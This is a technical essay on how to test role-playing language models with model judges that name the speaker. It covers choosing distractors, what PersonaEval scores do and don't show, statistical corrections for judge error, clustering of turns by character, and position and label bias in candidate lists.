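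Even when its assumptions hold, d′ does not correct for easy distractors. The list with the senator, the astronaut and the chef gives perfect accuracy and therefore an infinite d′. The measure is useful for comparing lists of different lengths when the tester chose their distractors in the same way.

### Cues that bypass the character

The simplest cue is a name. If a reply begins "As Edward III of England", the judge can identify the character from that alone. The tester can replace the character's name with a neutral placeholder in both the replies and the user's lines, but other names can be just as revealing. The judge could still recognize Edward from "my grandson Richard" or "my victory at Crécy", so the tester also has to mask relatives, titles and places.

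Setting and topic can identify a speaker even in a text with no names, as the harbour did for Tarrant. Test designers can fix this by drawing all the candidates from one setting and asking them the same question. For example, the pilot, the shipowner, the chaplain and the deckhand could each say whether the merchant's ship should leave tonight.

When the characters are famous, the judge can use facts it already knows about them. It may recognise Edward from a remark about his claim to the French throne, even if the description on the list never mentions it. Invented characters prevent this, because the judge can know only what their descriptions contain. But they also make the test less informative about how the model plays famous people.

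The last cue is wording that the reply shares with the character's profile. Testers may put the same profile in the role-player's prompt and on the judge's list. If the profile says that Tarrant "has refused to move a ship in fog since her brother drowned" and her reply repeats those words, the judge only has to match them. A role-player that recites its profile would do very well on such a test, even though it would be dull to talk to. To prevent this, the tester can reword the judge's descriptions.

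A simple program could pick the candidate whose description shares the most words with the reply, and its accuracy would show how much of the score word overlap could explain. Such baselines can be strong. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, where the task was to choose which department should handle an employee's request, a classifier based on word counts came within 0.7 percentage points of the neural model.

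### What the judge can score without the reply

A more general check is to withhold the reply and see whether the judge can still pick the right candidate. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran a similar test in *Artifacts or Abduction*, giving four models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always chooses the most frequent answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points. The models had almost no advantage on prompts they could solve only by having memorised the test answers, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

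The highest score without the question, 0.585, came on HellaSwag, the only one of the three benchmarks where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues suspect that differences in style revealed the right answers. A persona test could have the same flaw if the true character's description came from an encyclopedia and a model wrote the distractors. Adding candidates might not help. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model reached 51% accuracy on a ten-option visual benchmark without seeing the image or the question.

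*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that newer models can also answer without seeing the question. All 12 models tested beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 0.557 on grade-school science questions. In one item, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer to the hidden question, the model no longer chose the correct option. A pilot listed with three monks would stand out in the same way as the engine.

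The 2025 study argues that a model's success without the question is not always a flaw. The models' written reasoning often included relevant facts or attempts to reconstruct the missing question. In the science set, the reconstructed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore flags an item only if models can solve it from the options alone and their reconstructed question doesn't match the real one. This defence is reasonable for an exam, where working out the question may draw on the knowledge being tested. It doesn't carry over to persona identification, because a judge that hasn't seen the reply has no information about how the role-player performed.

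Dropping every item that the judge can solve without the reply may leave items that a different judge can still solve that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this kind of filter on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight shuffled orders, and Ovcharov removed the items that it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku scored 0.204, below the chance level of 0.25. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 0.515 on them.

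Most of the other models did no better on the filtered items than their preferences for particular positions would explain, but the filter failed against the strongest models, which a tester would probably want as judges. Rewriting the distractors pushed accuracy too low, to 0.168. A score that far below chance also indicates a leak, because the options still carry information about the answer.

A persona test can avoid the problem by having the same four characters answer the same question and showing the judge each reply with the same four candidates, in an order that doesn't depend on who is speaking. A judge that sees only the question and the candidates can't tell which of them wrote the reply, so it will average 25%, whatever its preferences and however strong it is. *Artifacts or Abduction* includes a similar format among its remedies, named after the Winograd schemas, in which paired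 questions share their options but have different answers.

This design restricts the questions to ones that every candidate could sensibly answer. The tester also still has to deal with cues within the reply, such as names and borrowed wording. Where a crossed design isn't practical, the tester can run the judge once with only the candidates and once with the candidates and the user's lines, and report both scores beside the main one. The second run matters more for a test like Ditto's, where the question about "your reign" would identify Edward.

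### Hiding the name from the role-player

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how much a role-playing model depends on recognising its character's name. They replaced the name throughout the prompt with "anonymous character", but left the rest of the profile and the names of other characters unchanged. A prompt for Harry Potter would still list Ron and Hermione among the anonymous character's friends. After the model replied, they restored the original name before scoring.

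Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o were tested on two benchmarks. One of them, CharacterEval, has 77 characters from Chinese works, and a trained scoring model rates each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the average of CharacterEval's five scores for consistency with the character.

| Role-player | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
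| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's fall was statistically significant, and Llama's score rose slightly. The largest change was in GPT-4o's score for behaviour that suits the persona, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607. On the other benchmark, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini compared the two versions of each reply and more often preferred the one written with the name. Peng and Chen conclude that hiding names lowers performance. The CharacterEval results support this clearly for GPT-4o but hardly at all for the other two models.

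Knowing the character's name may have helped mostly with style. Peng and Chen observe that replies had more of the character's tone and emotion when the role-player knew the name, and their prompt for GPT-4o-mini included the instruction "The more distinctive the speaking style, the better." A role-player that knew the name could therefore win the comparison even if its decisions were no truer to the character.

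The placeholder also didn't remove every clue to a character's identity. In one printed example, a model playing Draco Malfoy without his name brought up Longbottom's Remembrall, which the question hadn't mentioned. This detail may have come from the profile or from what the model learned about the books in training. Peng and Chen acknowledge that models may recognise a character from other people's names, nicknames or well-known traits.

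Peng and Chen restored the names before scoring, so their experiment tests how much the role-player relies on names but not how much the judge does. To test the judge, a researcher would keep the replies fixed and have the judge identify the speaker twice, once from a list with names and once from descriptions alone. Combining this test with Peng and Chen's method gives four conditions, which would show whether a famous name helps the model play the character or helps the judge recognise it.

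### Choosing the distractors

Different ways of choosing distractors make the same test measure different things.

| Distractors | What can separate them from the true character | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Period, place, occupation | The reply belongs to roughly the right world |
| Same work or setting | Relationships, knowledge, role in the story, voice | The reply suits this member of the cast |
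| Nearest profile | Whatever small differences remain | The reply preserves those differences, which may be trivial |
| Same voice, opposite values | The decision and the reasons for it | The reply keeps the commitment on which the characters differ |

Random distractors are easy to produce and can detect a role-player that has abandoned its part. Once models can reliably keep to a character's historical period, scores will cluster near the top and be a poor measure of how well models play the individual character. Taking distractors from the same work removes the period and most of the setting as clues, though a judge may still identify a deckhand because he calls everyone else "sir".

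Choosing the nearest profiles makes the test harder, but not necessarily more informative. If a computer ranks profiles by similarity of wording, the one nearest to Tarrant's could describe another cautious pilot who differs only in where she was born. A reply about fog might fit both women equally well, and then no judge could tell which of them was meant to be speaking. Someone should therefore check that each item has a defensible answer.

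People seem able to predict which distractors will be difficult. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, question writers labeled the wrong answers they expected to be the strongest distractors "partially valid". Models rated such an answer as more probable than the true one about two-thirds of the time. These questions were about history, though, and people may find it harder to judge how similar two characters are.

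Distractors that share the true character's style but hold opposite values are the most useful for testing commitments. Such a candidate may be worth adding to Tarrant's list.

- Nan Coyle, harbour pilot. Talks in clipped sea slang. Takes any ship out in any weather if the money is right.

In one of the rewritten replies, the role-player had Tarrant accept the double fee and sail. With Coyle on the list, Tarrant's dialect no longer outweighs that decision, so the judge picks Coyle, and this "wrong" pick reveals the broken commitment. However, the item tests only Tarrant's attitude to money and danger. Testing her loyalty to the harbour crew requires another distractor, one who would betray them.

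The opposite distractor, a pilot with Tarrant's principles and Vane's manners, tests her voice. Testing the same replies against both kinds of distractor would show whether a role-player had kept Tarrant's style, her commitments or both, as long as the judge can use each cue. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) isolates the effect of distractors in this way in a different task, finding the one faulty sentence in a list. Its two conditions differ only in the pool the distractors come from.

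### "None of these" and the generic assistant

Adding "none of these" lets the judge reject the whole list. But if the true character is always listed, that option is never correct, and the judge can ignore it without lowering its score. The tester therefore needs some items that omit the true character, and should report both how often the judge identifies the character when she is listed and how often it chooses "none of these" when she isn't.

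The two figures help distinguish a judge that can't recognise the character from one that tends to avoid choosing a candidate. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) makes a similar distinction in studies of perception, using trials with nothing to detect and a "nothing there" response. It also warns against ignoring the observer's bias when a task has more than two options.

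The judge's prompt has to define how poor a fit must be to count as "none". When Tarrant takes the merchant's money, her speech fits the description but her decision contradicts it. If the instruction is vague, one judge may name her and another may choose "none", and both could be following it correctly.

A "generic assistant" candidate lets the judge report that the role-player has returned to the model's default personality. Without it, the judge may attribute a bland answer about safety to the gentle chaplain, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the role-player confused two characters. To check that the judge recognises the default personality, the tester can include answers that the same model wrote without a persona, for which "generic assistant" is correct. The usual correction for guessing doesn't apply to the longer list, because neither of the added options is as plausible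 as a character in every item.

The assistant option is less useful when the model keeps the character's voice but makes its own default choice. Tarrant's refusal to sail in fog is also what a cautious assistant would recommend, and such overlap was common in *ANIMASK*. Coyle would be a better test of whether the persona affects decisions, since an ordinary assistant would probably tell the merchant to wait for the fog to lift.

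## How accurately language models identify a speaker

An identification score depends on the judge's ability to recognise a speaker, even when the tester chooses the candidates carefully. Zhou and colleagues released PersonaEval in August 2025 to measure that ability by itself, using human-written dialogue.

### How PersonaEval works

Each item has two turns of dialogue. The judge is told who spoke first and has to identify the second speaker from a list of candidates, each with a detailed profile. It reasons about the exchange and then gives each candidate a probability. Its answer counts as correct if the true speaker gets the highest probability.

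The items fall into three tracks. The literary track has 26,208 items from 771 English novels, and the drama track has 1,658 from Chinese screenplays. The expertise track has 699 from *Wired*'s "5 Levels" videos, in which an expert explains a subject to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and a fellow expert. The judge has to infer which of the five levels an exchange belongs to from its language and concepts. Of the three tracks, this one comes closest to testing the limits of a speaker's knowledge, though vocabulary will often be enough to identify the child.

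For novels and screenplays, the list has four names, including the true speaker's. Zhou and colleagues chose the three distractors with three text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They used each model to find the character whose profile was most like the true speaker's.

Zhou and colleagues then removed the easy items. They first dropped replies of fewer than 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "Exactly." Next, they had Alibaba's Qwen-max model answer the items and discarded every one on which it gave the true speaker a probability above 50%. This left 28,565 of more than 110,000 items.

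The private thoughts in the printed literary items were probably written by a model for the source dataset, CoSER, although Zhou and colleagues describe all their source data as human-authored. The thoughts don't read like the novels. Mark Twain narrates *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* in the third person, and "I'm torn between fear and a sense of responsibility" is not how Tom talks. The spoken lines are much closer to the books.

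### The scores

Eleven of the 19 models in the main results scored between 40% and 60%. The table gives a selection.

| Model | True speaker ranked first (%) | True speaker in top two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen-max | 36.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 43.4 | 84.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 91.3 |
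| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 92.6 |

Guessing would put the true speaker in the top two half the time, so the second column is less encouraging than Zhou and colleagues find it. They reason that a model that ranks the true speaker second was at least aware of the right answer. The chance level may be even higher, because in four of the five literary items that they print, the candidates include the first speaker, who can't also be the one replying. Ruling that person out leaves at most three names. A guess among three is right 33% of the time and has the true speaker in its top two 67% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than that. How many of the other items include the first speaker as a candidate is unknown.

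The models in the table date from mid-2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published PersonaEval scores for models released in 2026. Current models would probably do better, since the score rose by 17 points between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

Models trained to reason at length before answering generally had an advantage. In the clearest comparison, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, beat the same-sized Qwen2.5-32B by 16 points. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained less than four points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that judges need robust reasoning, but OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored only 41.7%, well below GPT-4.1, which isn't one. The expertise track doesn't measure quite the same ability, since o3-mini came last there with 29.8%, and the much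 older GPT-3.5 Turbo (45.1%) beat GPT-4.1 (34.7%).

ByteDance offers role-play versions of two of its Doubao models, and both identified characters less accurately than the originals on all three tracks. The newer one scored 38.7% on novels, compared with 44.9% for the original, and 34.1% on screenplays, compared with 47.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that memorised role patterns interfere with reasoning. The training may also have weakened the models' ability to follow unfamiliar instructions. CoSER's 8-billion-parameter role-play model couldn't produce a usable answer. The cause remains open because the comparison covers only two models from one company, and little is public about their training. Still, testers shouldn't assume that a model will judge well because it is good at role-play.

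On the literary track, adding one worked example to the prompt raised Qwen-max's accuracy from 35.9% to 44.2% and DeepSeek-V3's from 43.3% to 50.5%. With five examples, they reached 46.3% and 54.1%, so most of the benefit came from the first. Qwen-max's top-two score hardly changed, which means the examples mainly helped it choose between its top two candidates. They may simply have taught it that the first speaker can't be the answer. Asking the same model three or five times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference, so few of the mistakes were random.

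### One model's failures as the measure of difficulty

Qwen-max's low score is largely a result of the filter, which discarded items the model had answered correctly. Assuming Qwen-max was given all 110,000 items, it answered about 83% correctly, including the 36% of the remaining items that it later got right. The true figure is lower if the 110,000 includes the short replies removed beforehand. Either way, PersonaEval measures accuracy on roughly the quarter of the dialogue that was hardest for Qwen-max, so testers can't use it to estimate how often a judge would misidentify ordinary lines.

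Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be biased, and say the set is most reliably a collection of hard cases for Qwen models and others of similar ability. They recommend using several models in future. The bias also affects the ranking, because a model whose mistakes resemble Qwen-max's will score lower than an equally good model that makes different mistakes. Ovcharov's exam questions had the opposite problem, since questions that one model couldn't solve were still easy for a stronger one.

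Filtering also raises the share of faulty items. If the answer key is wrong, or two candidates are the same person, a good model will seldom give the keyed answer more than 50% probability, so the item usually survives. If 2% of the original items (2,200) were faulty and all of them survived, they would make up almost 8% of the final set. Some faults appear in the published examples. One list offers both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn", and another offers both "Tywin Lannister" and "Lord Tywin Lannister". The second list also marks Tywin as the correct answer, although the speaker talks about Tywin as his father and Zhou and colleagues' own analysis names Tyrion. That error may be in the paper and not in the data, but even a perfect judge probably wouldn't score 100%.

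### Humans and models on different items

Twenty volunteers, half undergraduates and half doctoral students, averaged 90.8% on 50 items with no time limit. Zhou and colleagues compare this with Gemini's 68.8%, but Gemini's score covers the whole benchmark, whereas the volunteers' items came only from those that DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence. DeepSeek-R1 therefore scored zero on these 50 items, and Zhou and colleagues report no other model's score on them.

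People might score higher or lower than 90.8% on a random sample, because they were tested only on items that DeepSeek-R1 got confidently wrong. A model is often confidently wrong when it misreads a decisive clue, and passages with such clues may be easy for people. Items on which DeepSeek-R1 was unsure, perhaps because the text really does leave the speaker in doubt, were excluded. The paper calls this choice conservative because people did well even on items that were hard for a model, which assumes that the same things make an item hard for both.

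The average also mostly reflects performance on novels, since 45 of the 50 items were literary. The volunteers scored 93% on those, 87.5% on the two expertise items, and 60% on the three drama items. The drama score is about the same as Gemini's on the full drama track, but three items are too few to support conclusions about Chinese screenplays.

The study shows that PersonaEval contains items that people find easy but that a leading model from early 2025 got wrong with high confidence. The 22-point gap between people and Gemini, however, has no clear meaning.

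*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) offers a fair comparison of people and models on a related task, because both judged the same items. The judges read a user's conversation history and decide whether an assistant's reply uses it properly. On the shared items, people recognised 94.4% of the replies that neglected something relevant about the user, while the best model judge recognised 63.9%. The model judges included 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Using a user's preferences properly differs from playing a character, but the result makes it plausible that newer judges still lag behind people on some judgements that depend on context.

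### What the printed errors have in common

The main example in Zhou and colleagues' paper comes from *Harry Potter*. Harry suspects Malfoy of plotting something and wonders to himself why Ron doesn't understand. An unidentified speaker replies that Harry is getting a bit obsessed. A reader can tell that the speaker is Ron because Harry's thought names him. A June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75% and Ron 10%, on the grounds that the reply was too measured for Ron. This answer is reasonable if judged by character alone, but it doesn't account for Ron's name in Harry's thought.

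The other four printed items are similar. In one, Huckleberry Finn says that they ought to leave town and addresses his companion as Tom, yet GPT-4o chose Huck, who was already speaking. In another, the candidates are Huck under two names, Uncle Tom from a different novel, and Tom Sawyer, so a reader can find the answer by elimination. DeepSeek-V3 split its probability evenly between Huck's two names. In the third, the speaker mentions "Mr. Weasley", which rules out Ron, who would say "Dad". In the last, the speaker is a son of Tywin Lannister who has been to Castle Black, and only Tyrion fits. A reader can solve all five items from names, forms of address, family ties and plot events, without considering what the characters would do.

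Software can attribute dialogue very accurately by keeping track of who is present. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) trained a small language model to find the speakers of quotations in 22 English novels. It was right for 94.5% of quotations overall and for 89.3% of those where the narrator doesn't introduce the speaker. Michel and colleagues say it outperformed an earlier design because it could link distant names and pronouns that refer to the same person. Their model had a long stretch of the novel to work with, whereas PersonaEval's judges had two turns and some profiles, so the scores aren't comparable.

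Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation for the models' errors. They suspect that models attend to surface cues such as speaking style, while people infer intentions. The evidence is the same handful of cases, and they don't agree. Gemini rejected Ron, citing his tone. However, GPT-4o chose Huck, citing his concern for justice, which is a value, and QwQ-32B chose Jaime Lannister, citing the word "kingslayer", which refers to a fact from the plot. These written explanations may also not reflect how the models reached their answers.

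*Style over Substance* reports controlled stress tests of newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on a different task. The judges assessed the quality of conversations among several people and didn't have to name the speakers. They could detect extreme changes of topic, but they preferred lines that sounded like an assistant to natural dialogue, and their agreement with human judgements was close to random.

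### From naming a speaker to rating a portrayal

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their scores that language models aren't yet fit to judge role-play, since a judge that misidentifies the speaker may mark down one character for another's words. But a rating judge normally has the speaker's profile in its prompt, as in the 1-to-5 rating that Li and colleagues use as a baseline. It can therefore decide whether a reply suits the character without having to identify the speaker.

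A judge can fail to identify who said a line and still rate correctly whether the line is in character. For example, a judge that can't tell whether "Gone six" is Tarrant's line or the deckhand's may still be right to rate it as in character for either. Such an item lowers the judge's identification score but gives no reason to doubt its ratings.

Success at identification doesn't guarantee good ratings either. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. It named the right persona out of 43 for 32.6% of a large set of posts and comments by simulated users, compared with 2.3% by chance. The classifier had learned from other texts by the same personas, an advantage that a judge with a short profile doesn't have. Still, a classifier that uses only these frequencies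 couldn't judge whether Tarrant had acted on her principles.

A narrower version of the argument holds. Suppose a judge rates one of Ron's lines four times, each time with a different candidate's profile in the prompt. If people can tell that the line is Ron's, but the judge rates it just as highly with Hermione's profile, its ratings would not show when a role-player drifted from one character into the other. A tester can run this check on any rating judge, and it is more relevant than a PersonaEval score because it uses the judge's own prompt and the tester's own characters.

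The argument also holds for transcripts with several speakers, where the judge has to keep track of who said what before it can rate anyone. The errors in the printed items came from losing track of this. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare judges' identification scores with the quality of their ratings, so how well one predicts the other is unknown. Separate evidence covers how well rating judges agree with people.

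### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the tester knows how often it makes them. Let q be the share of a role-player's replies that really are in character, which is what the tester wants to know. Let s be the rate at which the judge picks the target character when the reply is in character, and f the rate at which it picks the target when the reply isn't. The share of replies for which the judge picks the target is then

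observed = q·s + (1 − q)·f,

and solving for q gives

q = (observed − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the judge picks Tarrant for 70% of replies, with s = 0.85 and f = 0.25. Then q = (0.70 − 0.25)/(0.85 − 0.25) = 0.75. Out of 100 replies, 75 are in character, and the judge picks Tarrant for about 64 of those and about six of the other 25.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to model judges in general. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected score is too high when q is below f/(f + 1 − s), which is 0.625 with these rates, and too low when q is above it. A role-player that never stayed in character would score 0.25 and a perfect one would score 0.85, so a real improvement of ten points would appear as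 six.

#### Why the rates must come from the same test

PersonaEval can't supply s and f. Every line in a novel is in character by definition, so the test has no out-of-character replies for estimating f. Its accuracy corresponds only to s, and is measured on unusually hard items that no role-player wrote.

Both rates, s and f, also depend on which candidates the test includes. For example, adding Coyle, the pilot who sails for money, would lower f. The tester therefore needs people to read a sample of the role-player's replies from the same test and mark whether each is in character. The tester can then calculate s and f from the judge's picks on that sample.

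The value of f also depends on how the role-player fails. In Liu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised 93.2% of the replies that gave a relevant preference too little weight but only 25.5% of those that gave one too much, so its overall error rate would depend on the mix. For persona tests, the important difference is between losing a character's voice and losing her commitments. A judge might pick Tarrant for 10% of the out-of-character replies that lose her dialect, and for 90% of those in which she keeps the dialect but takes the money. If half the failures are of each kind, f is 0.5. With q = 0.5 and s = 0.85, the observed score is then 0.675.

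Suppose the developer now trains the role-player on dialect, so that all the replies that are still out of character use the character's voice. The same number of replies are in character, but f is now 0.9 and the score rises to 0.875. Correcting this score with the old rates gives q = 1.07, and the tester would at least notice that this is impossible. A smaller increase in f would give a plausible but wrong value.

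In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used two judges to mark exam answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, s − f was similar for both models, but in biology, one judge's s − f was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with shared rates, one comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. He recommends estimating the rates for each model separately and checking whether they differ before sharing them.

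#### How much the judge adds to human labels

Dividing by s − f also magnifies random error. With s − f at 0.6, an error of three points in the observed score becomes five points in q, and with s − f at 0.1 it becomes 30. The rates themselves are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

[observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − q)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + q²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

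where n is the number of replies that only the judge reads, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled replies that are in and out of character.

Suppose the judge labels 500 replies and people label another 100, 75 of them as in character. With the rates from the example, the 95% interval around the corrected estimate of 0.75 runs from about 0.61 to 0.89. Using only the 100 human labels would give a narrower interval, from 0.67 to 0.83, so in this case the correction is worse than doing without the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when their method beats human labels alone, which depends on q, s and f.

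A better way to combine the two sources is prediction-powered inference. The tester starts with the share of replies that people marked as in character, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's score on the other replies and its score on the labelled ones. If the judge is uninformative, the best fraction is zero, which leaves the human estimate unchanged. In the example, the best fraction is about 0.45, and the interval narrows slightly, to between 0.68 and 0.82. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, even the basic form of this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

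The older Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage when the labelled replies aren't a random sample. A good role-player might break character in only 5% of its replies, so a random 100 would contain about five failures, too few to estimate f. The tester could look for more, perhaps late in long conversations, but the labelled set would then contain too many failures. This would bias prediction-powered inference but not the Rogan–Gladen formula, provided that the extra failures are of the usual kinds. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of good answers among the labelled ones and found that the formula still worked. But when the labelled and test replies had the same share of good answers, a method that used the judge's finer-grained scores was much more accurate for the same number of labels.

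All of this treats the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that rates estimated from imperfect labels measure the judge's agreement with the annotator, not its accuracy. A tester who knows how often annotators err can correct for it, but only if the annotators and the judge err independently, which they may not do in a persona test. For example, a lively dialect could persuade both that Tarrant is in character when she takes the money, and comparing their labels would not reveal the error. Annotators should check each reply against a written list of her commitments.

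### Counting characters, not turns

The intervals above also depend on the assumption that each reply is a separate piece of evidence, but replies in a real test come in groups. All of Edward III's turns in Ditto's test reflect the same role-player's knowledge of Edward and habits in playing him, so a judge that recognises him in the first turn will probably recognise him in the second. Five turns from one character therefore provide less evidence about how the model plays characters in general than one turn from each of five characters.

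*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the usual measure of the loss, the *design effect*:

1 + ρ(t − 1),

where t is the average number of turns per character and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same character. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent replies they are worth. With 100 characters, five turns each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 500 turns are worth about 167. For an observed score of 0.70, the standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.035.

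Long conversations with a few characters give much less precise estimates. Ten characters with 50 turns each also give 500 turns, but even if ρ is only 0.3, those turns are worth about 32 independent replies, and the standard error is 0.08. More turns would hardly help, because with ten characters and that correlation, no number of turns could be worth more than 33 independent replies. A tester with a fixed budget should use more characters and fewer turns with each.

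*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends averaging within each group first, then computing the standard error from the spread of those averages. In a persona test, each character contributes one average. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites standard errors more than three times as large as the naive ones when repeated answers to the same item are grouped.

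*GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 characters for this method. With fewer, the standard error tends to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual confidence intervals fail on small grouped test sets, and recommends a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

When the score has also been corrected, the simplest way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap, which Fiedler uses throughout. A program draws characters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test. It keeps each character's turns and human labels together, recalculates s, f and q, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. To compare two role-players, the program should draw the same characters for both, so that an unusually easy or difficult character affects both scores alike.

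A developer testing an assistant with a single personality has no other characters to sample. The developer needs to know whether that persona will stay consistent in new conversations, so the conversation is the unit to average over and resample.

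## Position, label and option effects

A judge's error rates also depend on how the tester lays out the list. If a judge picks the first candidate whenever it can't decide, and Bess Tarrant always comes first, it will name her for many replies that could have come from any candidate, so both s and f will rise. If she always comes last, both will fall, although the role-player hasn't changed.

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the list, and *label bias* is a tendency to favour one because of its letter or number. The two are hard to tell apart in an ordinary list, where A comes first and D comes last. The number of candidates and the wording of their descriptions can also affect the choice, and reordering the list does not remove these effects.

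### A judge that guesses the first name

A judge that recognises the speaker in 60% of items and picks the first of four candidates in the rest would score 100% if the correct candidate always came first, because every guess would be right. If the correct candidate never came first, every guess would be wrong and the judge would score 60%. Running each item four times, with the correct candidate in a different place each time, would give an average of 70%. The usual correction for guessing turns this into (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, the share of items in which the judge recognised the speaker. The same correction would turn the 100% into 1 and the 60% into 0.47.

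Rotating the list also shows which answers were guesses. The table gives the judge's picks for "Gone six", a reply that doesn't reveal who is speaking.

| Order of the list | Judge's pick |
|---|---|
| Tarrant, Vane, Osric, Harker | Tarrant |
| Vane, Osric, Harker, Tarrant | Vane |
| Osric, Harker, Tarrant, Vane | Osric |
| Harker, Tarrant, Vane, Osric | Harker |

Each candidate gets one vote across the four orders, so the judge evidently has no reason to prefer any of them. When it recognises the speaker, all four votes go to the same person. Four runs in the first order would have given Tarrant all four votes, which would look like certainty. A majority vote over repeated runs, as in Ditto, has this weakness unless the order changes between runs.

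Real models can also be consistently wrong. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 500 commonsense questions five times each without changing the order, and the model got 34 of them wrong all five times. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models 20 times on the same 899 questions about teaching, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy was at most 0.43 percentage points. This stability is not evidence against position bias, because the bias would shift the score the same way in every run.

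### What a fixed order does to particular characters

Listing the candidates alphabetically gives some characters a permanent advantage. Sorted by surname, the four candidates are Harker, Osric, Tarrant and Vane, so Harker is always first. If the judge from the example reads 100 replies from each character, it will name the right speaker for all 100 of Harker's replies and for 60 from each of the other three. That makes 280 out of 400, or 70%, the same as with rotation, so the overall score does not reveal Harker's advantage.

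The results for each character, however, are badly wrong. The role-player appears to play Harker, the deckhand, perfectly and everyone else much worse. All 120 wrong picks name Harker, so the pilot, the shipowner and the chaplain all seem to be drifting toward that character. The order of the list causes these wrong picks, so a tester can't use them to see how a persona is drifting.

Position bias also affects extra options such as "none of these" and "generic assistant", because testers will naturally put them at the end. A judge that favours the last option would report too many returns to the model's default personality.

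Option order and length are unbalanced in the cultural-values benchmark *GYROval*. Each item offers two reasonable courses of action, and a model's score is the share of its choices that express a given value. The second option expressed that value in 129 of the 141 items where a simple text check could tell which option did. The second option was also longer on average, at 73 characters against 68, and more heavily hedged. A model that tended to choose the second option, or the longer one, would therefore appear to hold the value. The researchers kept the order fixed because a pilot had found no substantial order effects, but they have no record of the pilot's size or which models it used.

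### Letters or places

A tester can separate label bias from position bias by relabelling the candidates without reordering them. If the labels run D, C, B, A from top to bottom, a judge that favours the first position will still pick the first candidate, while a judge that favours the letter A will pick the last. The tester can also remove the labels and ask for the chosen candidate's name.

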